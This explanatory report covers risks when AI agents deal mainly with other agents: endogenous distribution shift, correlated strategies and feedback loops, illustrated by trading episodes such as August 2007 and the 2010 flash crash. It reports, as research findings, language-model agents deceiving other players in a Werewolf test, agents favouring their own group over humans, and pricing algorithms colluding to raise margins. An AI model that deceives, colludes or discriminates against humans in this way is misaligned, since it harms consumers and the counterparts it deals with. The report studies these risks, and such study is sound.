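# When AI agents deal mainly with other AI agents: measuring the change, testing for its failures and monitoring it

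## What changes when an agent's counterparts are other agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the Australian government, defines agents by this loop. The definition covers chess engines and self-driving cars as well as newer agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These newer agents can do a much wider range of work, such as checking in to flights or navigating a company's customer-service system. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterpart is the person or agent on the other side of an interaction.

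Developers have mostly built and tested agents to deal with people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems are developed and tested in isolation, although they will soon interact with one another in use. By the middle of 2026 they had begun to do so. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that companies rarely connect agents to one another on purpose and give narrow tasks to the agents that face customers. But consumers' own agents had started to use those same services, so a company can end up dealing with other agents without having decided to. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a scheme in Australia that lets cardholders at two banks authorise an agent to make purchases.

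### Shifts from outside and shifts from within

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. Some shifts have causes outside the system. For example, an electricity supplier might train a sales agent on enquiries from city flats and then start selling in a region of farmhouses, where customers ask about other things. The usual remedy is to collect enquiries from the new region and train the agent again.

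Other shifts come from the deployed agents themselves, because each agent's behavior changes what the others do. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) gives an example from control engineering, in which a controller has to plan its movements around those of other agents. Engineers first run the controller with no safety margin and record how the others move and how far the controller's predictions of them are off. From those errors they compute a margin, *q*, wide enough to keep the controller safe with a chosen probability, as long as the others keep moving as they did in the recordings. But a controller with margin *q* moves differently from one without it, and the others respond, so the recordings no longer show how they move. This is called endogenous distribution shift in the paper, and the problem is to find a margin that is still safe after the agents have reacted to it.

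*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general form. The standard model of sequential decisions contains a term P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. This probability does not depend on the agent's policy, π, which is its whole rule for choosing actions, so a given action in a given state is equally likely to lead to *s′* whoever takes it and however often. Once counterparts adapt to the policy, the probability depends on the policy too and is written P<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and a score on historical data is no longer a good estimate of performance in use.

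Retraining is a weaker remedy here because the other agents react to the new policy too, and the fresh data go stale unless those reactions shrink from round to round. Whether they shrink is a question for the theory of performative prediction, which deals with models whose deployment changes the data later used to judge or retrain them. Developers can't simply predict the reactions in advance either, because, as Trivedi and colleagues point out, no historical data exist on how others respond to a system that has never run at scale. They also argue that the harder a system exploits a regularity, the faster others adapt and destroy that regularity. This seems right where the others lose by the exploitation, but it is less obvious where they gain, as when a seller learns what its buyers like.

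In practice the two kinds of shift occur together. Reid and colleagues describe a restaurant-booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a few other booking agents, then six months later competes with dozens of them for scarce tables. The arrival of new agents is a shift from outside, and their change of tactics in response to the booking agent is a shift from within. The deployer may be able to tell from its logs only that bookings have become harder to get.

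### Speed, likeness, adaptation and signals

Replacing people with agents changes the pace first. A household may take months to notice that its electricity tariff has become expensive, while an agent can check every hour. Agents also change their behaviour faster. Trivedi and colleagues note that a policy change that takes an organisation months can take an AI system days. A failure can therefore spread through a whole group of agents before any supervisor steps in, and Reid and colleagues warn that procedures that refer problems to people, who work more slowly, become overloaded. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical models in which a few fast elements in an otherwise slow system are enough to produce abrupt changes, though they doubt how closely such models match real cases. Households that are slow to switch overpay for months, but they delay for different lengths of time, so they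 don't all leave a tariff at once.

Agents are also more alike than people are. Leading models are so expensive to train that few companies do it, but running another copy is cheap, so many agents can share a few underlying models. If a thousand people misread a tariff, they will do so in various ways and some of the errors will cancel, whereas a thousand instances of one model with the same instructions are more likely to make the same error. This matters even if the agents don't communicate. Hammond and colleagues note that similar strategies and a common signal are enough to make all of them buy or sell at once.

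Differences between agents can also cause harm. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American rule for making way for an ambulance (move to the right) and another on the Indian rule (move to the left), then put both in the same simulated traffic. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Whether similarity helps depends on the situation. Drivers on the same road benefit from doing the same thing, but customers of the same supplier may not benefit from all leaving in the same hour.

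When AI agents deal with each other, both sides can adapt to each other quickly. People, companies and regulators also adapt to machines, but more slowly. A single agent using Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, will arrive at the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents using it on one another can cycle indefinitely. Agents can also destabilise each other without learning. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. It helps to distinguish agents that react within a fixed policy, as those programs did, from agents whose policies change, because freezing the policies only fixes problems caused by the changes.

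Finally, some signals become less reliable. A request for a quotation used to suggest that a customer was interested, because asking took a person some effort. An agent can ask every supplier every day with almost no effort. The number of agents is also a poor guide to the number of people behind them. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues, so a thousand favourable reviews there might come from one person. Reid and colleagues also report a test built on the party game Werewolf, in which some players deceive the rest. The game is roughly even among competent human players, but the deceivers won 70% of the time among language-model agents, so a designer could not have relied on the human results to predict how agents would play.

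An agent's behaviour may also depend on what it believes about its counterpart. In an experiment in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), language-model agents divided rewards between members of their own group and members of another. They favoured their own group when everyone was an agent. The bias disappeared when they learned that the other group was entirely human, but it could return when they were unsure whether their counterpart was human. An agent's good behaviour towards people in a test is therefore weak evidence that it will treat other agents well.

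### The Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy

The broadest list of what can go wrong among agents is one that Hammond and colleagues prepared for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. It names three failures. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as the two driving models did. Conflict occurs between agents whose goals partly differ, and covers any outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others, from a lawsuit to an exhausted fishery. Collusion is unwelcome cooperation, typically among sellers. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

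There are also seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can produce any of these failures. One is destabilising dynamics. Systems that adapt to one another can cycle endlessly, change state abruptly or enter feedback loops, in which an agent's action changes what others do and their response changes its next action. This factor also includes distribution shift caused by other agents. Another factor, network effects, includes the danger that many agents built on similar models will fail together. The other five are information asymmetries, selection pressures, commitment and trust, emergent agency, and security.

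Destabilising dynamics and similarity between agents matter most when agents deal mainly with other agents. Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy supports this. It classifies the 2010 flash crash, a sudden fall in American share prices in which trading programs played a part, under network effects and destabilising dynamics, and under none of the three failures. Every program in such an event may be doing what its principal asked. Collusion is less central but still relevant, because sellers' programs that react to one another can also settle on a high, steady price, which a supervisor who looks only for turbulence will miss.

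Most of these dynamics had not yet emerged when the taxonomy appeared in February 2025, according to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's accompanying announcement. Hammond and colleagues add that research on unstable dynamics had mostly used small, abstract games and simple learning systems. Evidence from real use, with real money at stake, has to come from other sources.

### Trading as a precedent

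Financial markets have the longest and most detailed record of automated systems reacting to one another. Trading programs have dealt with other trading programs for many years, at speeds no person can follow. Exchanges keep timestamped records of orders and trades, so when prices move strangely, investigators can reconstruct who did what and in what sequence.

Trading programs were narrower than general-purpose agents. They took in prices and other market data, and they sent or cancelled orders. A general-purpose agent can also read the small print of a contract, write to a rival supplier or act on something another agent has told it. This might make agents less alike, because principals can give them more varied instructions, but it also creates more ways for one agent's output to change another's actions.

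Markets also have public prices, central records and exchanges that can halt trading, which most other settings lack. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, no operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, no standards body has brought operators together to arrange a way of stopping one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for doing so. Trading is therefore a good guide to the kinds of failure to look for, but not to how often they will occur elsewhere or how quickly anyone would stop them.

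### A retail electricity market

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a constructed scenario in which agents trading electricity read a favourable energy forecast and buy, other agents see the price rise and buy too, and reports of the rise bring in still more buyers. The scenario includes no measurements of such agents at work. Reid and colleagues describe the same mechanism for open environments in general: many agents act independently on a market signal that all of them can observe, and each agent's action becomes part of the signal that the next one reads. In the retail electricity market, which is easier to measure, a published tariff can serve as such a signal.

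An imaginary market has four suppliers and one million households. Each household buys from one supplier and may switch. At first agents choose the supplier for 10% of households, and later for 60%. The household is the agent's principal, and the agent's counterpart is the supplier or an agent that the supplier uses to sell or set prices. Each supplier starts with 250,000 households, the households that use agents are spread evenly across the suppliers, and every agent follows the same rule, which is to move to the cheapest tariff at once. Then one supplier cuts its price slightly, and the people who choose for themselves do not switch.

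| | Agents act for 10% | Agents act for 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households with agents | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Households that switch | 75,000 | 450,000 |
| Customers of the cheapest supplier afterwards | 325,000 | 700,000 |
| Customers of each other supplier afterwards | 225,000 | 100,000 |

When agents act for 10% of households, the supplier benefits from the new customers. At 60%, it must find electricity for 450,000 extra homes, perhaps at wholesale prices it had not planned for. It may then have to raise its tariff, and the agents would leave again. This is a worst case because it assumes that all the agents follow a single rule. Real agents would differ somewhat, and contracts and switching times would slow them down. We still need to measure how much they differ and how much the delays help.

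The first step for a company that deploys an agent in such a market, or for the market's operator or regulator, is to study the trading record, which shows what failures to look for. The second is to measure the share of counterparts that are agents, since the same price cut is harmless at one share and disruptive at another. The third is to test the agent against other agents before deployment. The next step is to measure how alike the agents act and estimate whether their reactions to one another die out or grow. Those results determine where to set limits, delays and halts. Monitoring comes last and continues indefinitely, because the agents and the share of households that use them will keep changing.

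## Correlated strategies in trading: August 2007 and the currency market

In the second week of August 2007, a group of hedge funds that picked shares by computer had unprecedented losses. Hedge funds are private investment funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. The losses began on 7 and 8 August, when American share prices rose overall, and no other kind of hedge fund reported large losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that the funds held many of the same shares, so when one or more of them sold in a hurry, the rest lost money and began to sell too.

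### The strategy and the week

Most of the worst-hit funds were market neutral. Such a fund might buy $100 million of shares it expects to do relatively well and sell short $100 million of shares it expects to do relatively badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. If the whole market drops by 3%, the loss on the first group roughly matches the gain on the second, so the fund should be safe from most market falls.

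Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of this type on several thousand American shares. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells the winners short. The amount it holds of share *i* on day *t* is

*w*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> = −(1/*N*)(*R*<sub>*i*,*t*−1</sub> − *R*<sub>*m*,*t*−1</sub>),

where *N* is the number of shares, *R*<sub>*i*,*t*−1</sub> is the share's return on the previous day and *R*<sub>*m*,*t*−1</sub> is the average return of all the shares. The strategy makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse. It loses when prices keep moving the same way, as they do if someone spends several days selling off a large portfolio. Heavy losses are therefore a sign that somebody is liquidating.

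Before trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as competition grew and trading technology improved. Funds could keep their returns up by borrowing more. Such a fund's leverage ratio is the sum of its long and short positions divided by its capital, so a fund with $100 million on each side and $25 million of capital has a ratio of 8:1. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund using the strategy needed a ratio of almost 9:1 in 2007 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998. They used 8:1 to estimate what a typical fund went through, and treated 2:1 as unleveraged because it was the ordinary regulatory limit.

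| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. A fund that kept all its positions until Friday evening would have been down about 5.5% for the week. Many funds had cut their positions by then and missed part of the rebound.

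### How one sale could spread

Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they call the unwind hypothesis, starts with similar holdings. Quantitative managers study the same historical data and tend to find the same patterns, such as good returns on shares that are cheap relative to earnings. Many also bought their risk models from the same few vendors. They could therefore build similar portfolios without communicating.

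Then one firm began selling off a large portfolio. The seller was probably a fund with several strategies, or a bank's trading desk, that had lost money on mortgages and needed cash. Shares are easier to sell than mortgage securities, so it sold its shares and bought back the ones it had sold short. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds lost money on both, although they had not traded and nothing had happened to the companies.

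The losses then led to more selling. Before Thursday's opening, many managers probably cut their positions, either by choice or because they had exceeded their lenders' limits. Each decision was prudent for the fund that made it, but together they caused Thursday's losses. On Friday prices moved back, either because the selling had ended or because new investors had noticed the bargains.

A small example shows why the lenders' limits matter. Funds A and B each own 4 million shares in the same company, priced at $100 each. Each fund has borrowed $300 million and has $100 million of its own capital, so its holdings are 4 times its capital. Their lenders allow a ratio of at most 4.5. The share price falls by $2.50 for every million shares sold, and for simplicity each sale goes through at the price before the fall it causes. Fund A loses money in an unrelated business and sells all its shares.

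| | Share price | B's shares | Value of B's shares | B's debt | B's capital | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $100 | 4.0m | $400m | $300m | $100m | 4.0 |
| After A sells 4m shares | $90 | 4.0m | $360m | $300m | $60m | 6.0 |
| After B sells 1m shares | $87.50 | 3.0m | $262.5m | $210m | $52.5m | 5.0 |
| After B sells 0.3m more | $86.75 | 2.7m | $234.2m | $183.8m | $50.5m | 4.6 |

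Fund B's first sale would have brought it back within its limit if the price had stayed at $90. But the sale lowers the price, so B is over the limit again and has to sell more. In this example each sale is smaller than the last, and B is left with about 2.6 million shares. If the price later returns to $100, B's capital recovers to only about $85 million, because it sold a third of its shares near the lowest price. With a limit of 6 instead of 4.5, B would have sold nothing and recovered all its capital.

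None of this depends on Fund B's opinion of the company. Khandani and Lo make the same point with an imaginary strategy that buys every share with an odd identification number and sells short every share with an even one. The identification numbers don't predict returns, but if several large funds followed the strategy and one of them liquidated quickly, all the others would lose money. The losses would grow with the size and speed of the liquidation.

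The simulated strategy showed no unusual losses in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and several bond funds collapsed. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares than in 2007, that less money followed share strategies of this kind, and that the funds borrowed less. The trading rule was the same in both years, so a supervisor who looked only at the rule would have missed what had changed.

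The funds' own risk models also failed to detect it. A strategy that buys losers and sells winners usually dampens price movements, and Khandani and Lo think its growth may have helped calm American share prices in the preceding decade. Low volatility in the historical data then seemed to justify more borrowing. The funds themselves caused this distribution shift, because the data came from a period when they were steadying prices and was a poor guide to a week when they all sold. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard-deviation moves, several days in a row", which suggests a faulty model more than bad luck.

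It was also hard for any one fund to protect the group. Funds keep their positions secret, so no manager could tell how many others held the same shares. If they had all agreed to borrow less, each would still have had an incentive to break the agreement and earn more while the others held back.

### How firm the explanation is

Nobody outside the funds has shown who sold first, or why. Khandani and Lo inferred the sequence from the returns of one simulated strategy, market indexes and a database to which hedge funds report voluntarily. Many of the funds in the headlines were not in that database. The leverage figure is also an estimate. Khandani and Lo call their hypotheses tentative and say that they cannot tell a forced sale from a voluntary one. Perhaps there was no single first seller, and several managers independently decided to reduce their risk at the start of August without realising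 how many others held the same positions.

The rebound on Friday, though, suggests that hurried selling caused the earlier falls, since bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. Losses were also largest in some groups of mid-sized companies, where these strategies were most attractive because the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in quantity.

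In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual transactions and revised the dates. Their simulations pointed to a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. They concluded that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had temporarily withdrawn money starting on 8 August. They also reported that the selling of similar portfolios began in July and continued until the end of the year. These findings support the idea of a coordinated retreat but make a single sale on 7 August look less important. The withdrawal of money adds another mechanism, since the same sale moves prices further when fewer firms are willing to buy.

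### Programs that traded alike without raising volatility

Currency trading data make it possible to test for correlated strategies on ordinary days as well as bad ones. *Rise of the Machines*, a 2009 Federal Reserve paper by Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, studied trades on EBS, a platform on which banks and some hedge funds exchange currencies. It used minute-by-minute data from 2006 and 2007 for the euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen pairs. EBS recorded whether a person or a program had entered each order, so the researchers did not have to guess. By the end of 2007, programs were on at least one side of nearly 60% of trading in the two dollar pairs and about 80% in euro–yen.

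The researchers could not see the programs' strategies, but they could see who traded with whom. Two programs that are both buying euros cannot trade with each other. If programs often try to buy or sell the same currency at the same moment, they will trade with people more, and with one another less, than they would by chance.

Every trade has a maker, who posts a price, and a taker, who accepts it. Write HC for the volume in which a human is the maker and a computer the taker, and likewise HH, CH and CC. If makers and takers meet at random, computers should accept prices from humans and from computers in the same proportion as humans do. The ratio

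*R* = (HC / CC) / (HH / CH)

should then equal 1, however much of the trading is automated. A value above 1 means that computers trade with one another less than expected.

In euro–dollar trading from September to November 2007, the average shares were 46.1% for HH, 22.5% for CH, 23.0% for HC and 8.3% for CC, which gives an *R* of about 1.35. Random matching would have made computer-to-computer trades about 9.7% of the total, so the shortfall was modest. Over the full two years, the average daily value of *R* was 1.45 for euro–dollar, 1.26 for dollar–yen and 1.69 for euro–yen. The daily value was above 1 on all 498 days for euro–dollar and on nearly every day for the other pairs.

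A high *R* could also come from people, rather than programs, behaving alike, because when computers trade less with one another, people must also trade less with one another. In a later version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues acknowledge this but think correlated programs more likely, because traders told them that early programs used only a few strategies. One of the most popular was triangular arbitrage, in which a program profits from exchange rates that are out of line by making three trades at once, such as dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars. *R* was highest for euro–yen, where this strategy made up a large part of automated trading.

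Chaboud and colleagues then asked whether more automated trading made prices more volatile. Volatile days may attract programs or drive them away, so a simple comparison can mislead. They therefore used the share of trading floors equipped for automated trading. A higher share leads to more automated trading, but a turbulent day cannot change the share because installing the equipment takes months. All twelve resulting estimates pointed to lower volatility, but only four were statistically significant, and none remained so with more flexible controls for changes over time. The estimated effect was also small, with a typical monthly rise in automated trading lowering annual volatility in euro–dollar from about 6.8% to 6.7%.

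That test concerns the amount of automated trading, which can be high without the programs being alike. The later version, with data from 2003 to 2007, tested similarity directly. When *R* was higher, opportunities for triangular arbitrage disappeared faster, presumably because many programs corrected the same error at once. The researchers also looked for excess volatility, measured by whether one five-second price change helped predict the next. *R* had no statistically significant effect on this measure in any of the three pairs, although the method had little chance of detecting one for euro–yen.

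This is the main evidence that correlation need not destabilise a market, but it is evidence about averages. Chaboud and colleagues (2014) write in the abstract of their final version that correlation did not appear to reduce market quality, "at least not on average". One exception in their data came on 16 August 2007, a week after the hedge funds' losses, when the yen rose sharply against the dollar at about 6 a.m. and again at noon, New York time. Both times, programs as a group sold dollars heavily, while people bought and sold in nearly equal amounts.

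Most observers blamed the carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at low interest and put the money into currencies that pay more. When they close these positions, they all have to buy yen. People with the same positions had also caused the yen to rise by about 7% in one day in October 1998, before programs could trade on the platform.

### What to look for among agents

Similar strategies had different effects in these cases because the shared rule pushed prices in different directions. Arbitrage programs buy underpriced assets and sell overpriced ones, so many of them acting together correct a pricing error sooner. A fund that sells because its holdings have fallen makes them fall further, and many such funds can turn a small drop into a large one. The hedge funds did both, steadying prices for years and then driving them down within days. Measurements from the calm years would have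 shown that the funds were similar, but the similarity would have looked harmless.

Anyone who checks a group of AI agents for correlated strategies should therefore compare their holdings, exit rules and risk limits, as well as their forecasts and everyday choices. When participants hold the same assets, one participant's exit changes the value of what the others hold. Shared exit rules and risk limits can make agents with different opinions leave together. Borrowing makes both problems worse, because a small loss can then be enough to reach a limit.

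In the electricity market with four suppliers, household agents might usually make different choices because they disagree about which tariff is best, yet most might share an instruction to leave any supplier whose credit rating falls below a certain grade. If a supplier were downgraded below that grade, those agents would all leave at once, and losing so many customers could weaken the supplier further. The suppliers might have a similar problem if they had bought the same wholesale contracts with borrowed money. If one had to sell its contracts, the price would fall, and the others' lenders might ask for more collateral.

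Such rules will not show up in logs from ordinary months, because nothing has triggered them. A deployer can find its own agent's rules in the agent's instructions and in its contracts with lenders. The market's operator or regulator can find out whether other agents have the same rules by asking every deployer what would make its agent leave.

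## Flash crashes: how trading programs amplified one another

The hedge funds of August 2007 reacted to one another over days, but trading programs can go through a similar sequence in minutes. The result is a flash crash, a large price move that happens and mostly reverses within minutes, with no news to explain it. The best-documented case began in the market for American share futures on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, spread to the shares themselves and was largely over in little more than half an hour.

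Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash later that year. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues analysed every trade in the futures contract where the fall began, using records that identified each trading account. The two studies are not independent, because the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the paper, and Kirilenko, Kyle and both colleagues had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

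### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The contract was the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders can buy one to bet that the index will rise, or sell one to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago.

Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and buy orders were thinning out. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled. For a sale of this size within the preceding year, the company had used both people and programs, some of which took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more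 than five hours. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold a position for long. Kirilenko and colleagues identified them by looking for accounts that, in the three days before the crash, bought and sold throughout the day while keeping their net holdings very small relative to their trading. Of the more than 15,000 accounts in the market, the 16 most active that fit this pattern made up the high-frequency group, which did 34% of the trading on those three days. Nearly 200 less active accounts that also fit the pattern, which the researchers call market makers, did another 10%.

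Such firms buy from a seller who arrives now and sell to a buyer who arrives a little later, but they can't absorb a large imbalance for long. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, the market makers never more than 1,500, and the two groups combined never more than 6,000. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors who were building them up bought. A group that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. The arbitrageurs bought futures in Chicago and immediately sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the selling to the share market.

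High-frequency traders then began to reduce their own holdings, selling about 2,000 contracts at whatever price was on offer, and the price dropped further. In the last seconds of the fall, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the joint report. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato.

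By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds because pending orders would have moved the price too far. The safeguard was designed to stop cascades, in which one automatic sale lowers the price enough to set off the next. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

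Many individual shares did worse, because buyers had withdrawn from them as well while small investors' stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level, were still arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. CME Group said in testimony that month that its futures markets had worked properly and that it had not cancelled or repriced a single trade. That can be true even though the share trades were cancelled, since each futures trade was valid under CME's rules and the damage appeared mainly outside the futures market.

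### Volume without buyers

Tying a sale to volume is usually a sensible precaution, because high volume normally means that many people want to buy, so a seller can sell more without moving the price much. This fails when programs resell to one another. A contract that passes through five programs before reaching a lasting owner adds six trades to the volume, even though there is only one lasting buyer. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, explained that this extra volume made the selling program speed up.

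A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that other traders exchange *B* contracts a minute for reasons of their own, and that programs resell each contract from the large seller *m* times. If the seller sells *S*<sub>*t*</sub> contracts in minute *t*, the market's volume is *B* + (1 + *m*)*S*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the next minute's sale is

*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 0.09 × [*B* + (1 + *m*)*S*<sub>*t*</sub>].

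One extra contract sold now therefore leads to 0.09(1 + *m*) extra contracts sold a minute later. This number is the gain of the feedback loop, the factor by which each pass round the loop multiplies a disturbance. Sales level off if the gain is below one. The gain exceeds one when 1 + *m* is greater than 1/0.09, or about 11, and sales then keep growing until the seller has nothing left to sell.

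The table shows the seller's sales when the others trade 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Resales per contract (*m*) | Gain | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Eventual level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.09 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 900 | 1,710 | 2,439 | 3,686 | 9,000 |
| 11 | 1.08 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 5,280 | none |

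With nine resales, the loop is still stable, but the seller ends up selling about nine times as fast as it would with no resales. A deployer who checks only whether the gain is below one would miss this increase.

Reselling alone probably did not bring the real market near the dividing line. If a contract goes through *n* trades between a lasting seller and a lasting buyer, intermediaries account for (*n* − 1)/*n* of all the buying and selling. High-frequency traders and market makers together accounted for about 38% on 6 May, which implies an *n* of about 1.6. Even a share of 49%, as in those last seconds, implies an *n* of only about 2. An *n* of 11 would require a share of about 91%. With an *n* of 2, the gain is 0.18, and the program sells about a fifth more than 9% of the other traders' volume.

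But the program also counted trades by everyone else who reacted to the falling price, such as arbitrageurs and investors with stop-loss orders. Volume for the whole day was more than twice the average of the previous three days. The true gain was therefore higher than 0.18, but it is unclear by how much. The model does establish that the 9% rule worked in the wrong direction. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, and it could not tell a busy market from one with willing buyers.

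### The disputed role of the large sale

Waddell & Reed, the fund manager behind the sale, objected to the attention it received. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it pointed out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's volume. The figure is right but is a poor measure of the sale's effect, because much of that volume came from firms that bought and sold the same contracts within minutes, while Waddell & Reed sold without buying back. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's position since the start of the year, and more than twelve times the most that all the high-frequency traders and market makers together held at any one time.

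The timing of the sale is a better argument in the company's favour. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when trading paused at 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices rose. A large, fast sale was therefore not enough to push the market down once buyers had returned. The fall depended at least as much on how many traders were willing to hold contracts as on how many the program sold.

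Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never used marketable orders, which trade immediately against someone else's standing order. If so, the program only waited for buyers, and the more aggressive selling came from others. But Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's own trades and found that about half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. This weakens Nanex's argument considerably. American prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he intended to cancel, but it is disputed whether those orders made much difference.

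Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on the connection between markets. The same basket of shares trades as a futures contract in Chicago and as a fund in New York. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together. When they stop, a seller in Chicago can reach only the buyers in Chicago, and selling there becomes very expensive. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices on different trading venues moved apart just before the crash, and the shares for which this happened first were also the first to crash.

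Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events fits their explanation, but it would also fit a common cause, such as firms withdrawing from every market at once because prices had become too volatile. Their account is compatible with the regulators' joint report, in which arbitrage spreads the selling from futures to shares. For Menkveld and Yueshen, though, this link between markets gives the seller access to more buyers, and the market becomes more fragile when the link breaks. Cutting the connections between groups of agents might therefore contain a failure or make it worse, depending on which side has spare buyers.

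### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

The market for American government bonds is the largest and most liquid of its kind. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was the reverse of a flash crash: the price jumped and then fell back. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. It had moved further in a day only three times since 1998, each after a major policy announcement. The only notable news on 15 October was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, released an hour before the yield's sudden fall.

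The U.S. Treasury (2015) and four other agencies examined the transactions and found no single cause. Investors had been closing bets on higher interest rates, which helps explain why yields fell that day. But their positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes, and no single large trade appeared to have set off the move. The agencies call these findings preliminary.

In this case, banks widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell, and for a time they offered almost no bonds for sale on the main platforms. Specialised trading firms, many of them high-speed, kept their gap narrow but reduced the quantity they would trade at those prices, so someone watching only the gap would have thought these firms were behaving normally. Trading volume reached a record even as the banks and trading firms pulled back.

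Some of that volume came from firms trading with themselves, so ownership didn't change. A firm can do this by accident if it runs several programs that don't coordinate. Such self-trading rose during the twelve minutes, but the agencies also found it on other days and could not say whether it contributed to the move. A surge of cancelled orders also slowed the futures exchange's computers just before the move began, and the agencies were equally unsure whether that contributed.

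### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar in less than a minute, then recovered most of the loss within ten minutes. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) follows the orders second by second, using data from a platform that handled 5–10% of trading in the currency pair. In the minute before the fall, orders near the current price totalled about £60 million, which was plenty. Sell orders began to outnumber buy orders at about 00:07:00, and seventeen seconds later almost no buy orders were left. Buyers came back after half a minute, disappeared again soon after 00:09, and began to return more steadily at about 00:09:30.

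The three Bank of England economists then estimated how far the pound should have fallen given the imbalance between buying and selling. Past data implied a drop of between 1.03% and 2.87%. The pound fell by 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, so a large sale could account for that part of the fall but not the rest. This is perhaps the clearest measurement from any of these events of how much other participants' reactions added to an initial push, although the estimate relies on a model fitted to calmer periods.

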